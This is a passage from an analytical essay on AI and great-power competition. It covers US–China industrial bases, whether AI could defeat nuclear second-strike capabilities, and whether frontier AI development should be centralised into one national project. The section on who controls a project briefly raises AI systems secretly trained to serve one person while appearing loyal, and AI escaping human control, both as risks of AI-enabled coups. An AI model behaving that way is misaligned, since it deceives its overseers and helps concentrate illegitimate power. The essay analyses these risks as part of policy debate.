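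Sampling evenly from wide ranges can show which conditions lead to divergence and whether a result depends on one particular choice of numbers, but not which conditions the real world will meet. Drawing each value independently also treats all combinations as equally plausible, whereas technology that is hard to copy might, for example, also be hard to deploy.

The equations make extreme gaps easier to reach because they measure the gap in logarithms. If a logarithmic gap of 0.1 doubles every year, the leader starts about 11 percent ahead and is about 600 times ahead six years later. Sytsma acknowledges that followers might catch up faster as the gap grew, in which case the gap could become very large and then stop growing.

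Income per person is also an awkward measure of national power. At market exchange rates, US income per person is already roughly six times China's, more than the fivefold gap at which Sytsma's interventions begin. China has about four times as many people, so a 100-fold gap in income per person would mean about a 25-fold gap in total output.

Sytsma's main model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, so more AI adds to the labour force however few people are still working. In an appendix, he relaxes this assumption and finds that deployment gaps matter less while people still do much of the work, but that this reduction disappears as AI takes over. This result holds if people and AI are good but imperfect substitutes. If there were essential work that only people could do, adding more AI would eventually contribute almost nothing, and the supply of people to do that work would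 limit both the leader and the follower.

The model also leaves out wars, alliances, trade and AI that escapes human control. Its most useful result is the set of conditions for divergence, because governments can try to measure whether wider use improves AI and how much of the leader's income goes into hardware.

### The American and Chinese production bases

In the Second World War, the United States had both the largest industrial base and, by the end, the most important new weapon. Today it leads in AI, while China has the larger industrial base. The table uses 2024 figures for manufacturing from the World Bank, robot installations from the International Federation of Robotics, electricity from the energy think tank Ember, and private AI investment from Stanford HAI.

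| Measure | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing value added | about $4.7 trillion | about $2.9 trillion |
| Industrial robots installed | about 295,000 | about 34,000 |
| Electricity generated | about 10,100 TWh | about 4,400 TWh |
| Private AI investment | about $9 billion | about $109 billion |

Private investment figures overstate the American advantage in AI because they leave out much of what the Chinese state and large companies spend. The robot figures also overstate China's advantage in automation, because they count robots of very different quality. Neither country has an automated production base yet, and most industrial robots repeat fixed movements.

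If the United States and China both doubled their automated output every year, the United States would need a head start to make up for its smaller base. Measured by current manufacturing, it would need log₂(4.7/2.9) years, or about eight months. Measured by electricity, it would need 14 months, and by robot installations, just over three years. A seven-month lead in AI would not be enough on any of these measures, although the United States, the European Union and Japan together manufacture more than China.

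China might also build faster. A factory takes nine months to build in China and two years in the West, a difference more than twice as long as the American lead in AI. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still win the industrial one. Such an outcome seems quite possible for China if its companies develop, copy or download capable AI soon after American companies get it.

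Computing power is the main American advantage in such a race. Robots need AI to control them, and China is short of chips, so its factories might at first produce more robots than its AI could use well. If each robot needs only a small, cheap chip, this shortage will matter less, and China's industrial base will count for more than the American lead in data centres.

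## Whether a technological leader could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that led the world in both AI and factory output would still have to deal with its rivals' nuclear weapons. The combined economy of the United States and South Korea is about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, but they have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on technology and national security, gave this example in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours.

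North Korea protects itself with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A state with this capability can refuse demands that threaten its survival, however poor or backward it is. A technological leader that could take it away could dictate terms to that state. Much of the argument for decisive strategic advantage therefore depends on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power.

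In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published by RAND, James Fearon compares conventional war to wrestling, where size and skill decide the outcome. He likens a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. Kim Jong Un probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him, so he can outbid much stronger opponents.

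This protection is limited because only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and a threat to use them is believable only when the stakes are very high. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "subnuclear dominance" for a position in which a state can subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for example with a cyberweapon that wrecks infrastructure. They distinguish this from a "strategic monopoly", which would remove deterrence as well. A leader with subnuclear dominance might control most non-nuclear countries, take disputed islands or claim most of the resources in space, which few governments would risk nuclear war to prevent.

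### The nuclear revolution and its critics

*The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, is the best-known account of how nuclear weapons changed politics. Jervis argued that if neither side can protect itself in an all-out war, neither can win one. *Variable MADness* quotes the results he expected once both sides had a second-strike capability: peace between the superpowers, few crises, a status quo that was fairly easy to maintain, and political outcomes that had little to do with who had more weapons.

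Caitlin Talmadge, introducing H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, describes this as the mainstream view among scholars for decades. But the superpowers kept building weapons aimed at each other's arsenals, which makes little sense if the numbers didn't matter. Their governments may have misunderstood their situation, or they may have doubted that their arsenals were safe. In the 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter had warned in RAND's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that having bombs and bombers was not enough to deter an attack.

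Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that nuclear arsenals are becoming more vulnerable to attack. States have protected their weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, hiding them, and keeping many of them. According to their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance today. Better sensors have made weapons harder to hide, and arsenals have shrunk since the Cold War.

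The improvement in accuracy is enormous, but it doesn't guarantee that an attacker would destroy every silo. If an attacker fires two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead works independently, each silo has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, but the chance of destroying all 200 is only 13 percent. With three warheads per silo, it rises to 82 percent. The country under attack might also launch its missiles before the warheads arrive.

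The argument that nuclear arsenals are becoming vulnerable applies less clearly to submarines. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press give no valid technical basis for thinking American missile submarines are vulnerable. Lieber and Press say that states can still protect their arsenals, and expect this to be hardest for weaker countries with small ones. Their disagreement with Jervis is therefore narrower than it sounds, since he describes what follows when both sides can retaliate and they question how long some countries will be able to.

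### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of most large arsenals to find. Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they occasionally collide. An attacker would have to find every missile submarine at about the same time, in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Winter-Levy says one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

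AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many sources, including sonar, satellite images of wakes, and instruments that detect how a steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field. Underwater drones could carry some of the sensors. In response, navies could jam the sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep their submarines in well-guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that the United States could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, and Russia could put its own in Lake Baikal.

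The best argument that these countermeasures could fail is that there may not be time to put them in place. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The United States would not yet have deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, and undersea sensing would already be fifty years beyond what the designers might have expected at the end of that submarine's life.

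Pruet and colleagues work for OpenAI, which develops the AI that might cause this acceleration. They present the acceleration as an illustration and say they avoid predicting timelines. They acknowledge that nobody has confirmed an AI-aided breakthrough in the high-temperature superconductors that could make magnetic sensors much more practical.

Even with a century's worth of scientific advances, the attacker would still have to manufacture the sensors and drones, place them across the oceans (sometimes in waters that rivals patrol) and keep them working. That would take years at anything like today's speed, and rivals would see much of it. Even with all this in place, the attacker could practice following individual submarines but could not rehearse sinking them all. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

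### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move when satellites are least likely to see them. AI seems better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. The United States probably collects more images and signals than its analysts can examine. The trucks also appear in parades, and photographs of them could help train software to recognise them.

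In most unclassified models, an attacker fires nuclear warheads at the whole area where a mobile launcher might be, so it doesn't need the launcher's exact location. AI helps the attacker by making that area smaller, but the launcher's owner can make it larger again by driving faster. If a truck can go in any direction, doubling its speed quadruples the area it could reach before a missile arrives. The owner can also use decoys and nets over roads, which are cheap, and none of these measures requires advanced AI.

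Software that searches existing satellite data could improve within months, without any construction for a rival to notice. This makes launchers the most likely target of a sudden, hidden advance. But the software would be hard to test, because the attacker could check it only against launchers it had already found by other means and would learn little about the ones it had missed.

### Missile defence

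A missile defence would have to track warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, pick them out from decoys and hit them, all within half an hour of launch. AI could improve the tracking and perhaps help design lighter interceptors. But the attacker can usually add missiles and decoys for less than the defender pays for interceptors, and can use weapons that change course unpredictably. Winter-Levy mentions a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but not Russia's.

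Such a missile defence would take years to build. Rivals could watch the tests and interfere with what the AI learned, for example by making their own missile tests misleading. They could also bypass the defence. Russia is developing Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly in response to American missile defence. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into the leader's country in advance, as traffickers do with drugs.

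### Interfering with command systems

An attacker might not need to find the weapons if it could stop the order to fire them. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including early-warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. AI is quickly getting better at attacking computer systems, and Winter-Levy considers this route the most plausible and the hardest to assess.

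States can protect themselves by keeping critical equipment off outside networks, using several kinds of software and communication, and burying command posts, some of them 700 metres deep. Governments have also planned for losing contact altogether. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead.

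AI might write the malicious code for an attack on a rival's command system in days, but getting it into the system could take much longer, and keeping access would risk discovery. A test on the real network might look like the start of a nuclear attack, so the attacker would have to test on a model built from incomplete intelligence. The effect would probably be temporary, and Fearon notes that the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications returned.

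### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

A disarming strike has to work against every weapon, so even small failure rates matter a great deal. If each of *N* weapons has an independent chance *p* of being stopped, the chance that none gets through is *p*^*N*. SIPRI estimated that in early 2025 North Korea had about 50 warheads and China had about 600.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | None of 50 gets through | None of 400 gets through | None of 600 gets through |
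|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 61% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 67% | 55% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 96% | 94% |

Against 400 weapons, an attacker that stops each with 99 percent probability should expect four to get through. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping them all, it must stop each one with about 99.97 percent probability. Missile defence could help. If a strike stops 99 percent of the weapons and a separate defence catches 90 percent of the rest, the combined rate is 99.9 percent, and the chance of stopping all 400 rises from 2 percent to 67 percent.

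The calculation assumes that the fate of one weapon has no effect on the others. A shared failure in the command system would break that assumption, because a single fault could stop all 400 at once. Let *q* be the chance that interference silences the whole arsenal for long enough to destroy it. If the interference fails, the attacker still has its 2 percent chance, so its total chance is

*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.99^400.

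If *q* is 50 percent, the attacker has about a 51 percent chance of complete success. *q* must be about 90 percent for that chance to reach 90 percent. The attacker's success therefore depends almost entirely on one cyberattack that nobody has been able to test.

Shared failures can also ruin the attack. Suppose every part of the strike relies on the same software, which has a 99 percent chance of working perfectly and a 1 percent chance of failing completely. Each weapon still has a 99 percent chance of being stopped, and an average of four still get through, but there is now a 99 percent chance that none gets through and a 1 percent chance that all 400 do.

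Real arsenals fall between these cases, since one submarine carries many warheads and one good decoy design can protect many launchers. Fearon doubts that even AI far beyond human ability could reliably estimate an attack's chance of success, because thousands of steps have to work and there are no real attacks to learn from. Edward Geist of RAND, whose research he draws on, goes further and argues that combining all the sensor data may be computationally impossible. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Proving this impossible would be a surprisingly strong result, given how freely an attacker can choose what data to collect.

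Some strategists reject the requirement that an attacker stop every retaliatory weapon. They think a government gains a great deal if it can reduce its losses from twenty cities to two, and the United States has long planned on this basis. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that American nuclear strategy still rests partly on the premise that victory in a nuclear war is possible. If each of 400 weapons independently has a 99 percent chance of being stopped, the attacker has a 24 percent chance that no more than two get through, and it is almost certain that no more than ten will. Whether a leader would accept ten nuclear explosions is a political question that better AI does not settle.

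### The Gulf War comparison

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had one of the world's largest armies, but the coalition had better sensors, stealth aircraft and guided weapons, and won the ground war in 100 hours. He put the deaths at 292 coalition soldiers and at least 20,000 Iraqis.

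The Gulf War shows that an advantage of a few decades in military technology can make a large army nearly useless. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. If it had been able to destroy Riyadh or Tel Aviv, the coalition would have had to consider whether Saddam Hussein would do so once he was losing. The coalition might still have driven his army out of Kuwait, but marching on Baghdad would have been far more dangerous.

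The same war also produced some of the best evidence that disarming an opponent by force is hard. Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia from mobile launchers, and coalition aircraft flew well over a thousand sorties against the launchers. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) found no indisputable proof that the aircraft had destroyed a single one. As Lieber and Press point out, today's radar satellites and drones are much better, but a state that has spent decades hiding nuclear missiles should also be better at it than Iraq was.

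Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to find nuclear weapons with improved sensors and disable them with huge numbers of tiny drones. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in a 2025 commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, think he could be right, though they add that arsenals may prove quite resistant. The drones would need an automated production base that does not yet exist, and some would have to reach submarines in mid-ocean.

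### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than the threatened state adapts. If it does, the leader may have a window in which the other side's arsenal is vulnerable. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, also argues that a large lead in AI could undo mutual assured destruction.

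From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. According to Lieber and Press, it sometimes trailed every one on patrol. But the Soviet Union still had its land-based missiles, so the United States never came close to being able to disarm it.

The strongest reason to doubt Fearon's conclusion is that a very fast intelligence explosion could open several windows of vulnerability at once. The countermeasures he proposes are mostly sound, but a state needs months to build decoys and years to build new submarines. The leader would also face delays, because its armed forces would have to build the weapons, trust the AI and plan an attack with no room for error. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were.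 American leaders did not attack the Soviet Union even before it had a nuclear bomb.

### The ability to disarm and the fear of it

A government can fear a disarming strike that its rival cannot carry out. A workshop held at an American weapons laboratory and summarised by the Center for Global Security Research (2026) found that Russia and China appear to think the United States could still disarm them, even after they have spent more than a decade modernising their forces. Advances in AI that rivals cannot observe could increase this fear. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

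Fearon also considers this more likely than a planned attack. If each side thinks the other may be about to strike, each has a reason to go first. Measures that make an arsenal harder to destroy can add to the danger. Missile trucks that drive faster have more accidents, and officers who can launch without orders from the capital may do so by mistake.

A leader that wants to use its advantage for blackmail has the same problem as a state that threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project, since revealing its method helps the rival counter it. If the leader proved that it could find submarines by their wakes, for example, the other navy would know to run its submarines deeper or slower. A leader that keeps the ability secret can use it only by attacking.

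A government might also give in to demands it could safely refuse if it wrongly believed its arsenal was useless, so a technological leader could gain from exaggerating what its AI can do. But the same belief might lead the government to attack first or hand launch decisions to a machine. Pruet and colleagues point out that a state is less likely to strike pre-emptively if it believes it has time to respond to a rival's progress.

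## One national project or several developers

A country that gained a decisive advantage through AI would still have to settle who controlled the technology at home. Some Americans want one national project to build the most capable systems, as the Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb. Others want several developers to keep competing, usually with more supervision than they have now.

Centralisation means bringing a country's or bloc's frontier AI development into one project. It differs from government control, because a government can own a developer without merging it with its competitors. A government can also control developers it does not own. In June 2026, for example, a single American order took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market for 19 days.

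### The case for one project

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would not leave superintelligence to a start-up. The government could do this without seizing the companies, by signing defence contracts with them, as it does with Boeing and Lockheed Martin, or by bringing AI developers and cloud companies into a joint venture. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site.

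Aschenbrenner also argued for such a project. He thought start-ups could not protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service. He would rather trust a president, who has to work with courts, Congress and an established chain of command, than a company head who answers to very few people.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made the best-known official proposal in its 2024 annual report. It called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI (quoted in Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The Commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Pentagon to give AI its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first. The companies would not have had to merge, so the proposal was looser than the comparison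 to the Manhattan Project suggests. The Commission also gave little evidence in the report that China was racing to AGI.

A single project could combine the computing power now divided among American companies. IFP estimates that 16 times the computing power is worth about 13 months, or 3.25 months for each doubling. A project that pooled the chips of five equal developers would have five times as many as each has now, which is worth about seven and a half months at that rate. The gain over the largest developer would be smaller because the companies are not equal and need many of their chips to serve customers.

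A single project would also have no domestic competitor, so it could delay a model for more testing without the risk of losing customers to a company that tests less. It might also be easier to protect, because the government would have fewer computer systems to guard and could give them its best security.

### Effects on racing and security

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, questions each of these benefits. Hadshar and Davidson are most confident that nobody should be sure centralisation would be good. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

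They accept that one project would reduce racing between American companies, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project might still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies too. Competition also has some benefits for safety, because companies have reason to look for faults in one another's systems and may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their competitors.

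A single national project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If pooled computing power gave the United States a larger lead, it could slow down when AI became dangerous and still stay ahead. But China might pool its own developers' chips in response. On the scale above, merging four equal Chinese developers would move China forward by six and a half months, which would cancel most of the American gain. A large project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and China might try to slow it down, for example by blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

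Centralisation would probably make it harder to steal a model's weights, but it would also give thieves more reason to try. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect it to protect better against criminals and less capable governments than against China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying. Some security risks grow with the number of people and buildings, so a very large project could be harder to secure than several small ones. The government could also provide strong security for several companies, or require them to buy it.

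The Manhattan Project supports some of this caution, since its secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs from passing secrets to the Soviet Union. When one project holds all the best work, one well-placed spy can steal more of it. However, several poorly protected companies may leak just as much. Hadshar and Davidson also say they are not security experts.

### Who would control the project

A single project would hold more power than any one of several developers, and no other developer could check it. Competitors have the skill to recognise each other's misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell customers their best systems to keep up with one another, whereas a single project could reserve its best systems for itself and the government.

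The worst outcome would be for the people in charge to use the project to seize power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could make coups easier by removing the need for many people's cooperation. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials might not refuse such orders. Someone could also train a system to serve one person secretly while appearing to serve the government. Fewer outsiders could detect this in a single project.

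Having several developers would not remove the danger, since one company could still pull far ahead of the others or work closely with a president. Gibbons, a nuclear policy scholar, points out that the heads of AI companies already make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. She compares this to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons. Merging the companies would leave fewer people with such power over AI, but they would have more of it.

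A well-designed project could have independent inspectors, limits on what it may do, and a duty to sell access. Hadshar and Davidson think these safeguards would be weaker than competition because the government could change its policy, whereas a company that stopped selling good products would lose money. They have seen no plan that would clearly stop a project from ignoring its restrictions once it had become very powerful.

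The choice partly depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that centralisation cuts that risk by a fifth but adds three percentage points to the risk of a dictatorship. If the risk of losing control is 10 percent, centralisation reduces it by only two points, but if it is 40 percent, the reduction is eight points, which outweighs the added risk of dictatorship. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent, and say that people who think it is much higher could reasonably disagree with them.

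### The wrong model for AI

The comparison with the Manhattan Project may also mislead governments about what they would be centralising. The government was the bomb's only customer, but AI is a general-purpose technology that ordinary businesses can use too. If Jeffrey Ding is right, a country gains most from such a technology by spreading it through its economy. A secret project that gave priority to military work could therefore develop a capability first and still slow its wider use.

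Customers and investors also pay for most AI development, whereas only the government would have paid for a bomb. According to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, Anthropic alone has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the next ten years. A project that stopped selling its models would need the federal budget to cover such sums. It would also lose what developers learn from millions of users.

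Gibbons believes nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. She cites two experts who point out that releasing a widely usable technology that others can improve has no equivalent with nuclear weapons. She finds the analogy helpful only in some respects and wants the government to have more time to deal with AI's dangers.

Supporters of centralisation can reasonably answer that only the most capable systems need a national project, and that companies could still sell everything else. But the boundary would keep moving. A system that only the government may run this year could match an ordinary product two years later.

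### What the United States has built

In February 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". That November, President Trump created the Genesis Mission, which his administration also compared to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department runs the mission, which uses AI, supercomputers and quantum computers to speed up scientific research. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the mission's director, Darío Gil, wants to double, within ten years, the productivity of the roughly $1 trillion that Americans spend on research and development each year.

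The Genesis Mission is a large research programme, but it does not combine frontier AI development into one project. It received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects in its first year. The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with $159M* reports that universities lead 168 of the first 278 projects, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organisations 4. The projects include a simulation of a fusion device and a search for better ways to extract rare earths. Teams typically own what they invent, and the government gets the right to use it.

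FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts the commitments of about 15 federal agencies at more than $5 billion. Companies have promised another $2.5 billion, mostly as computing power and access to their models. Together, these commitments equal about 6 percent of the $122 billion that Epoch AI considers equivalent to the Manhattan Project's most expensive year. Both houses of Congress rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and Senate appropriators proposed about $468 million for Genesis work instead.

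The government's dealings with frontier developers are separate from Genesis. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. He also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the phrase now also covers ordinary AI in official American documents. Amazon's founder and the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

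Each company that signed promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes from the text:

- technical controls that monitor what its models can do and stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

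The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The companies said it might make sense to turn the steps into law later.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, the defence official Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

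The force has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI and the government's role. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts the days from its first official meeting on 15 October, which makes the deadline 12 February 2027. Trump's science advisers will write a separate report on cybersecurity, biological risks and control of AI models. Michael will build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches and other incidents.

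The Super Intelligence Force can advise and apply pressure, but it does not direct research. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the force will leave most risk management to the industry. It is supposed to recommend improvements the government can make under existing law. Its leaders have told companies they will not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, and Kupor said the government would not "sit around and wait" for companies to check themselves (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that Congress has not authorised any lasting strategy.

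The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. According to National Law Review, its job is to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and to serve as the department's contact with the Super Intelligence Force. The task force gives the government a more organised way to enforce the law, but no role in building models.

On 3 December the companies gave the force their first deadlines. They agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and each will aim to have its board committee meet by then.

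None of this has centralised development. The developers still choose their own research, own their models, keep their computing power separate and compete for customers. The American arrangement is still closest to private firms with state backing, although the government watches the firms more closely than it did a year ago. It could yet become the project Aschenbrenner predicted, since his forecast period runs for another two years and the Super Intelligence Force can continue past its deadline or pass its work to a permanent agency.

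### Public ownership

Some critics want the government to take over the AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and argues that it is too dangerous to leave to a few very rich people. The Italian political party Five Star Movement has called for "state-run" AI to protect public institutions from large technology companies.

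Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have asked for more government involvement, but neither has proposed nationalisation, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Palantir's head, Alex Karp, accuses both companies of wanting the state to take on their legal liabilities and support their finances. Karp also has an interest in the outcome, since he sells software to governments and favours partnership between the state and industry.

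In June Trump suggested something much smaller, that the government might take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further (Tech Times, *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes*, 2026). Trump's model is the government's 2025 investment in the chipmaker Intel, which gave it about 9.9 percent of the company and no seat on the board. OpenAI had discussed a 5 percent government stake, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI is seeking, that stake would be worth $70 billion.

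A stake of this kind would give the public some of the profit but little control, and the government would make money from companies it was supposed to supervise. Full nationalisation would give the government control and answer Ackerman's objection to private owners, but would make it easier for a president to misuse the technology. It would not necessarily create a single project, since a government could own several AI companies and let them compete.

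Adam Thierer opposes both government control and government ownership of AI in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks every major new technology prompts such proposals. The Common Dreams article takes a position between his and Ackerman's. It proposes that Congress require licences and independent tests, and give a public authority the power to stop dangerous systems, before Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. It argues that Anthropic's computing commitments, about 80 percent of which the company reportedly cannot cancel, would make any pause very expensive.

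### China's competing developers

China's government has set national goals for AI without merging the companies that develop it. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The science ministry then asked Baidu to lead in self-driving cars, Alibaba in city management, Tencent in medical imaging and iFlytek in speech. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI were founded in 2023, after the ministry had made these choices.

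In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should use its "new whole-nation system" to develop AI, according to Xinhua, the state news agency. The phrase recalls how China concentrated resources on building nuclear weapons and satellites, though the "new" version gives companies a larger role. Xi also emphasised practical uses. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027. The policy focuses much more on spreading AI through the economy than on reaching AGI first.

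The Chinese state supports the industry at almost every level. It started a 60 billion yuan AI investment fund (about $8 billion) in January 2025 and helps pay for chips, data centres and electricity. But RAND's *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese AI policy, also stresses the role of private companies. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Moonshot's investors include Alibaba. The two companies compete, and both publish the weights of leading models, which a government running a secret national project would have good reason to forbid.

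China does not appear to have a single AI project. Outsiders cannot rule out a secret one, but a project large enough to compete at the frontier would need many chips, and China's known developers are already short of them. China's programme to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is much closer to a single national project. Reuters reported that Huawei coordinates companies and state research institutes across the country in an effort to make advanced chips without foreign suppliers.

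The Chinese government could probably centralise AI faster than the American one. It has more influence over banks and private companies, and it already tells developers which foreign chips not to buy. If the United States decided to create a single project, China might have a reason to use that power.

### Contracts, shared training and licences

Governments have several options between full centralisation and voluntary promises, and defence contracts are the most familiar. The government pays for particular systems and sets security rules, while the companies keep their staff and sell other products. This arrangement makes foreign theft harder and gives the armed forces access to good models. It also keeps several groups of experts outside the government who might notice and expose abuse. But contractors depend on their main customer, and they may merge. The Defense Department reported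 in 2022 that the number of its main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 in the 1990s to five.

Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only safety testing and pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from huge amounts of data. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Such a project would pool chips for very expensive work without controlling every use of AI, and the companies would have strong systems of their own that they could use to check the project. China might still see it as a bid for dominance, and each company that received a model would be another place to steal it from. Developers now spend more on the later stages of training than they did in 2024, so a monopoly on pre-training would cover less of the work.

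A related proposal would keep several projects but require the leader to sell the others the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. (Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips.) A tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, so if effective computing power doubles every six months, the rule allows a lead of about 20 months, longer than most estimates of the American lead over China. If it doubles every month, the limit is just over three months. The permitted lead would therefore shrink as progress sped up, which is when a lead would be most dangerous. The rule would not restrain a foreign rival, and might help one by spreading valuable weights to more developers.

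Governments could also let several companies compete but require them to get permission before training a much more capable system. That would limit racing between domestic companies without making the regulator the owner of the technology. A foreign rival would carry on developing unless it accepted the same rules, and a president could still use the licences to reward friendly companies. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may allow something milder, an organisation in which developers regulate themselves. American stockbrokers already have such a body, but a government agency supervises it and can overrule it.

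Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who expect the cost of training to reduce the number of projects to one whatever governments do. If training costs each developer $100 billion and the market is worth $250 billion, two developers that split the market would each earn $125 billion and cover their costs. Competition would probably lower prices, though, so the market would have to be worth more than twice the cost of training before a second developer entered. High costs may well leave only a few developers, but competition law and the benefits of different approaches would help to keep more than one.

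### An international project

Forethought has also proposed an international AGI project modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States led in satellites in 1964, but it wanted other countries to use and help pay for the network. Eleven countries founded Intelsat that year, and Comsat, the American satellite corporation, managed it.

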